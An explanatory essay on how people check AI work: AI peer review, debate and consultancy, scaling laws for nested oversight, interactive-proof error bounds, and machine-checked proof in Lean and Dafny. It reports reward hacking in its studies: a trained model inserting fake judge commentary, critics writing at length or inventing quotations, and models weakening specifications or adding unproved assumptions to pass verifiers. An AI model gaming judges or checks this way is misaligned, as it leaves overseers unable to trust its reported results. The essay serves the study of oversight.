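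About 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists rated 82% of these as correct. AI reviewers also repeated each other much more than people did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, against 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered only 46% of the points that the human referees raised.

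Replacing one of three referees with a model would therefore lose little variety, but replacing all three would lose a lot. The models shared weaknesses that the referees did not have. They often misunderstood the customs of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over several files, and exaggerated small problems. All three models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The study also cannot measure the share of faults caught, because nobody knows how many the 82 papers contained.

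### How debate works

A reviewer who is weaker than the author may be unable to judge the work even with plenty of time. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work. Debate is one of the best known. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and a typical version works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question and opposite answers to defend.
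2. Each writes an argument for its answer.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies to it, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and chooses an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives the reward.

The method relies on the assumption that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. A false answer has to conflict with the facts somewhere, and the opponent only needs to find one such place. Suppose one system defends a calculation of 1,024 steps, and its opponent knows the calculation contains a mistake. The opponent asks for the intermediate result after step 512. If that result is wrong, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After ten such questions, the two systems disagree about a single step, which the judge can check without understanding the rest.

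This works only if the critic can locate the mistake. Theorists worry about arguments so complicated that neither side can find the faulty step, even if the critic knows the conclusion is false. They have proposed modified rules to deal with this. The two systems could also cooperate to deceive the judge, so the usual reward gives one side whatever the other loses.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it but hears from no opponent. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles asking one chatbot for advice, and a judge who doesn't know enough to ask the right question may never discover what the consultant left out.

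### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct what a judge already believes. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In all, 507 people took part in debate, consultancy or group discussion. They chose between the two statements before and after, and roughly half began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

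| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
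| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, a decline |

Debate improved people's accuracy, but consultancy did not. The gain may overstate the effect of debate, because the debate group began below 50% accuracy and random changes of mind would have moved it towards 50%. Random changes would not explain why it finished above 50%. But more than four in ten answers were wrong after the debate, so one debate is far from a dependable check.

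Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Their evidence is weak, because the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. The two debate groups had similar final scores, but the uncertainty allows for a difference of more than 13 points in either direction.

The results for weaker models were mixed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about 85% correct, so they had less room to improve than people did. When the researchers put true or false beliefs in the models' instructions to make them more like the human judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Most of the others showed no significant gain, and Gemma got worse, so a debate can make a weak judge less accurate.

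One result counts against the assumption that lies are harder to defend. After some debates, panels of seven AI judges discussed the question. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Variety among the judges seems to matter in discussion, as it does in review.

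### Debate as a source of training reward

A judge's verdict can also serve as the reward in training. If the judge keeps making the same mistakes, they do lasting damage, as human graders' repeated mistakes do.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how accurate such rewards would be. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. Debate improved the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The accuracy measure gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

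In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. In one of the other pairings, the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, the share that included its own check fell from at least 67% without a critic to at most 31% with one. This resembles automation bias in people.

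Even when the critic is the better judge, a developer might leave the decision to a weaker model, because the developer may have grounds to trust a small, older model but not the powerful one that supplies the criticism. Later rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts, so a single independent critique would have been nearly as useful and taken less computation. Models were better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, including those where debate failed. This advantage in checking is therefore of little use if the critic's is no larger than the judge's.

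Nobody trained a model on these rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model, on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the reward, r, was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to act as a critic, for which the reward was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the reward was 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

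Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It began inserting text made to look like the judge's own commentary, and well before the end of training nearly every solution contained some. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's decisions remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

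Critics learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials they won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. This limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the team weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution they were attacking. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

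The team also instructed the model to give wrong answers, as a mild test of bad intent. Training overrode the instruction, and the model resumed solving the problems. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a learned aim that the model has a reason to hide. Mathematics also suits debate unusually well, because every problem has one right answer and a critic can point to a faulty line.

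### When the gap in ability grows

The weaker judges in these experiments were not very far behind the systems they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave models ratings like those of chess players. If the opponent's rating in a particular game is g points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

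1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

This is 50% at equal ratings and 1/11, or about 9%, at a gap of 400 points. A model's rating in a game may not match its general ability, so the researchers measured both. They measured general ability using a public ranking in which people compare models' answers.

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. This avoids a large capability gap between any overseer and the model it checks, but every step has to succeed. If four independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one step fails, an untrustworthy system becomes the next overseer.

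At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

In debate, judges performed better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that held for future systems, improving the judge would help more in debate than in games where the opponent also improves. However, the games were simple, and the models played dishonest roles because they were instructed to. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are poor forecasts for current systems, though the fall in success as the capability gap grows is more likely to persist.

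### Checks with known error rates

A supervisor doesn't need to match a system's ability if she has a test that a false claim will probably fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what such tests can guarantee. It draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power.

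A classic test checks the product of two square matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose a model claims that A × B = C. The verifier writes down a random column r of zeros and ones, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. The two always match if the claim is true, and they differ at least half of the time if any entry of C is wrong, however the model arrived at C. For tables of 100 rows and columns, computing A × B the usual way takes a million multiplications, but one test needs at most 30,000.

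Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes one correctly performed check, so q is 0.5 here. People make slips, so let k be the lowest chance that the verifier carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

s = 1 − k(1 − q).

The verifier rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after n passes. In this simple case, the two error bounds are:

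- The chance of accepting a false claim is at most sⁿ, whatever strategy the model uses.
- The chance of accepting a true claim is at least (a × k)ⁿ, where a is the lowest chance that an honest model answers each question adequately.

The rounds need not be independent, but the values of q, k and a must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. The verifier must also have time for all n checks. With q = 0.5, k = 0.98 and a = 0.99, the bounds are as follows.

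| Checks passed before acceptance | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9% | 81% |
| 14 | 0.008% | 65% |
| 21 | 0.00007% | 53% |

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also adds a chance that someone's mistake will cause a true claim to fail. A tired or hurried verifier has a lower k, which worsens both bounds. Small checks can help because people are more likely to perform them correctly than long ones.

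Random checks are inefficient when a false claim is wrong in only one place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking one at random has a 5% chance of exposing the error. An organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements is more efficient.

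The guarantees depend on figures that each application has to supply. The researchers ran simulations with models in both roles, but did not measure how reliably people perform the checks. More seriously, nobody has a test with a known q for a claim such as "this business plan will harm no one". An AI critic may raise a persuasive objection, but if it raises none, the verifier cannot convert that silence into a probability without a value for q. Claims that people can state exactly are easier to handle, because people can use a proof checker to verify them without trusting the author.

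## Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that reads an argument written in an exact language and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who relies on the result must understand what it states and trust the checker, but need not trust the author. The most widely used proof checker is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

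### How a checker works

The author supplies a statement and a proof. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. The proof could be:

1. m = 2a for some whole number a, because m is even.
2. n = 2b for some whole number b, because n is even.
3. m + n = 2a + 2b, by substitution.
4. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), by the distributive law.
5. m + n is twice a whole number, so it is even.

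At each line, the checker tests whether the rule produces exactly that result. If the author had written 2(a + b) + 1 in line 4, no rule would produce it and the checker would reject the proof. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the outcome, and neither does length if the computer has enough memory.

Most of Lean exists to help authors find proofs. A small part, the kernel, does the final check, so errors elsewhere in Lean should not let a false proof through. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for AI, because the kernel treats every proof as untrusted. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the design already lets mathematicians who have never met work on the same proof. A language model can contribute in the same way.

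The method also works for programs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that searches a list for a value x and returns a position i, counting from zero. If x is absent, it returns the length of the list. The specification has three conditions:

- i is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
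- No item before position i is x.

The program starts at position 0 and moves forward until it finds x or reaches the end. To prove the third condition for lists of any length, the author supplies an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the search. Here the invariant is that no item before the current position, i, is x. It is true at the start because nothing comes before position 0, and each move keeps it true because the program moves forward only when the current item is not x. It is therefore still true when the search stops. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can check this reasoning automatically. Intel's proofs about division circuits rely on the same idea.

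### Guarantees in place of tests

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a way to run a stranger's program safely, which he called proof-carrying code:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only certain parts of its memory.
2. A programmer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish.
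4. It checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Step 3 stops the sender from attaching a valid proof about a different program. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the policy. The sender has the hard task of finding the proof, while the owner's check is quick and doesn't depend on who the sender is.

The programming language Rust builds a similar guarantee into everyday work. In older languages such as C, a program can free a piece of memory and then use it again by mistake, when that memory may already hold something else. Attackers exploit such errors, and tests catch only the ones they happen to trigger. Rust's compiler includes a borrow checker, which enforces three rules: each value has one owner; other parts of the program may borrow the value, but a part that can change it must be the only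 borrower at that time; and no borrow may outlast the value. The compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules, so programmers don't need to test ordinary Rust code for this class of error. They can switch off some protections in sections marked "unsafe", but a reviewer can find those sections with a text search, or forbid a model to write any.

Both methods work against a malicious genie, because the check doesn't depend on the author's aims. A sound checker rejects every program whose proof doesn't establish the specification, so the catch rate, c, for violations of the specification is 1, however capable the author is. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to check the proof it receives. The engineer Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, only the existence of the proof matters, not its contents.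 A malicious model therefore has to exploit the statement, the checker, or effects that the statement omits.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that "the output is in ascending order". There is a short, valid proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

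| Specification | A program that satisfies it | Output for the list 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list | (empty) |
| The same, and it contains the same values as the input | Removes repeated values | 1, 2 |
| The same, and each value appears as often as before | Has to sort the list | 1, 2, 2 |

The last version allows only one output for any list of numbers. But if the program sorts job applicants by score, it can still put tied applicants in any order, so a malicious author could always place a favoured group first among them. The buyer could prevent this by requiring tied applicants to keep their original order.

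The specification also doesn't cover running time or the program's other effects. A program that meets it could take a century to finish, or send a copy of the list to a competitor. A buyer can exclude some of these effects by running the program without network access or by adding conditions to the specification. Others are harder to express. Trail of Bits notes that attackers can use differences in timing to work out a password, but most programming languages give programmers no way to require that code always take the same time.

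### Who writes the specification

If the model writes the specification as well as the program, it can make the proof easy. According to Ma and colleagues, it can weaken the program's guarantees, exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. They trained models using a reward based on the verifier's results, so they had to block all of these methods. Their system compares the specification in each submission with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. A program that passes the verifier by altering the specification scores less than one that keeps the original specification but has an incomplete proof.

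A high verification rate can mean little even without cheating. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing programs in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a common benchmark, but 94.7% of those had no condition on their result. The verifier had established that these programs would finish, for example, but not that their answers were right. The method's prompt hadn't asked for such conditions, so the fault was in using the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

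Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties each proof to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, the researchers describe a program meant to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

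A model that sees a faulty program may write a specification that matches the fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which the verifier accepted an incorrect program because of an AI-written specification. These cases were much rarer than rejections. In more than half of them (82% for GPT-5.5), the incorrect program had misled the model, rather than the specification merely being too weak. A sensible precaution is to have someone else write the specification before the program exists.

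People get specifications wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications. The agents found arguable errors in 80 specifications, and another 13 problem descriptions had more than one defensible reading. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. AI reviewers are evidently useful for checking specifications, though they may share blind spots with the model that wrote the program. A person should also be able to read the specification, which gets harder as it grows. The median specification was 16 lines long in Ma and colleagues' textbook-style benchmark and 117 in one based on real software projects.

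### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians face the same problem of matching a formal statement to what they meant. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

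Nobody had formally checked the three withdrawn manuscripts. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but that these three did not. The error is therefore not evidence against Lean, which would have rejected the invalid step.

Xena Project, a blog about mathematics in Lean, recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code:

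- Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second checker agree?

Its example of a mismatch is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that allows any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a valid proof would hide it.

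For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result. The blog's author expected the remaining checks to succeed but noted that nobody had yet done all of them.

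Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The statement in the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most unusual groups. Proofs can also be difficult to compile. Anthropic reports that its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, and the blog's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

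An author can declare a claim to be an axiom instead of proving it, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether a proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. It also asks whether the build includes the file that contains the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own articles. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements in the articles claimed more than the files proved.

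### Errors in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd ones by 3n + 1. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had skipped a check. The proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated error that its developer had already fixed. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a short proof that exposed the kernel error.

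In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura supplied some evidence that independent checkers can help. An AI specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and people still have to trust the compiler and other software used to run the kernel. To reduce the risk from errors in that software, the developers made a second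 version in Rust, because the same error is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

In November people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its developer, Breitner, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit errors in Lean unless told to. A malicious model would have a reason to try, but it would need a proof that exploits an error in every kernel the user runs.

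A verified program can also fail in parts that the proof doesn't cover. A tester who attacked one program verified in Lean found no fault in the proved code but two elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

### How often models succeed

Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checked proof was the labor it required. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. Models now do much of that work. In a March talk, de Moura (*Lean*, 2026) described how a general-purpose AI had translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the translation correct for every possible input.

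Progress has been rapid. In one set of results from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model succeeded on 76.4% of tasks in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the initial success rate on that benchmark in Lean was 27%. The most recent results vary greatly from one test to another.

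| Source and test | What the AI had to supply | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, DafnyBench | A program and its proof, for a given specification | 93.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, SWE-Proof | The same, for behaviour taken from real projects | 100% |
| Sosso and colleagues, sound CLEVER problems | A specification, a program and its proof | up to 96.2% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, harder contest problems | A specification, a Rust program and its proof | 7.8% |

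Models are also very good at proving facts about existing programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Claude Fable 5 that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, and 597 of 600 conditions from existing verification projects. The researchers then made harder tasks by having AI write Rust programs and statements about them. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. Its success rate on true statements may be higher, because the researchers also asked the AI for some false ones, which can't be proved.

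The 100% result on SWE-Proof overstates how often the language model fixed real software. The proofs were about a separate Python model of the behaviour each fix required. When the language model also had to change the actual project, its changes passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5% of cases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending proof from programs to the effects of an AI system on the world. Such a system would need three components:

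- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a water tank, and the water must never exceed 80 °C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 °C a minute with the heater on and never rises with it off. Ordinary software lets the AI turn the heater on for the next minute only if the water is at 78 °C or below. If the water starts the minute at 78 °C or below, it stays at or below 80 °C for that minute. If it starts above 78 °C, the heater stays off and the temperature doesn't rise. By induction, water that starts at or below 80 °C never exceeds it, whatever commands the AI sends.

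The proof covers the real tank only if the world model is right. If sunlight can warm the water while the heater is off, the proof remains valid but the water may get too hot. Suppose the chance of harm is at most ε when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most δ. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guaranteed bound is only about 1%. A better world model would improve that bound much more than a better proof would. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building such models is a large research programme, and they expect AI to help.

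A more basic objection is that most requests have no adequate specification. Somebody who asks whether to leave her job wants advice that suits her savings, her family and her hopes, some of which she may not have put into words. The instruction "buy the house for under £300,000" is exact, but it permits lying to the seller. Proving that either request was handled harmlessly would require a definition of harm that covers effects on people, which nobody has.

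A technical request can be incomplete even when it includes exact code. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three returned n + 1. In Python the number can grow without limit, but C does not define what happens when the result is too large for its type. The correct translation depends on what the original programmer intended in that case.

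Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a partial specification still limits the damage. Nobody can prove that an agent negotiates well, but ordinary software can enforce a spending limit, and engineers can prove that the software blocks every offer above it. The agent might still lie to the seller, so such a proof replaces only part of the review.

| Kind of task | What people can prove now | What still needs other review |
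|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The formal statement follows from accepted axioms | Whether it is the theorem the author announced |
| Ordinary Rust code | The code is free of a large class of memory errors | Whether the program does its job |
| Sorting, searching, compression and similar functions | The result is correct for every permitted input | The specification, and effects it omits |
| Agents with tools | Their actions stay within exact limits | Whether the permitted actions are harmful |
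| Advice, negotiation and most writing | Very little about the content | Almost everything that matters to the user |

Engineers are trying to extend proof to larger systems. In April 2026, the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced a project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura's slides, *Lean* (2026). Encryption suits proof well because its designers can define exactly what an attacker must not learn. But a proof that a message stays secret would not show that the advice in the message is good.
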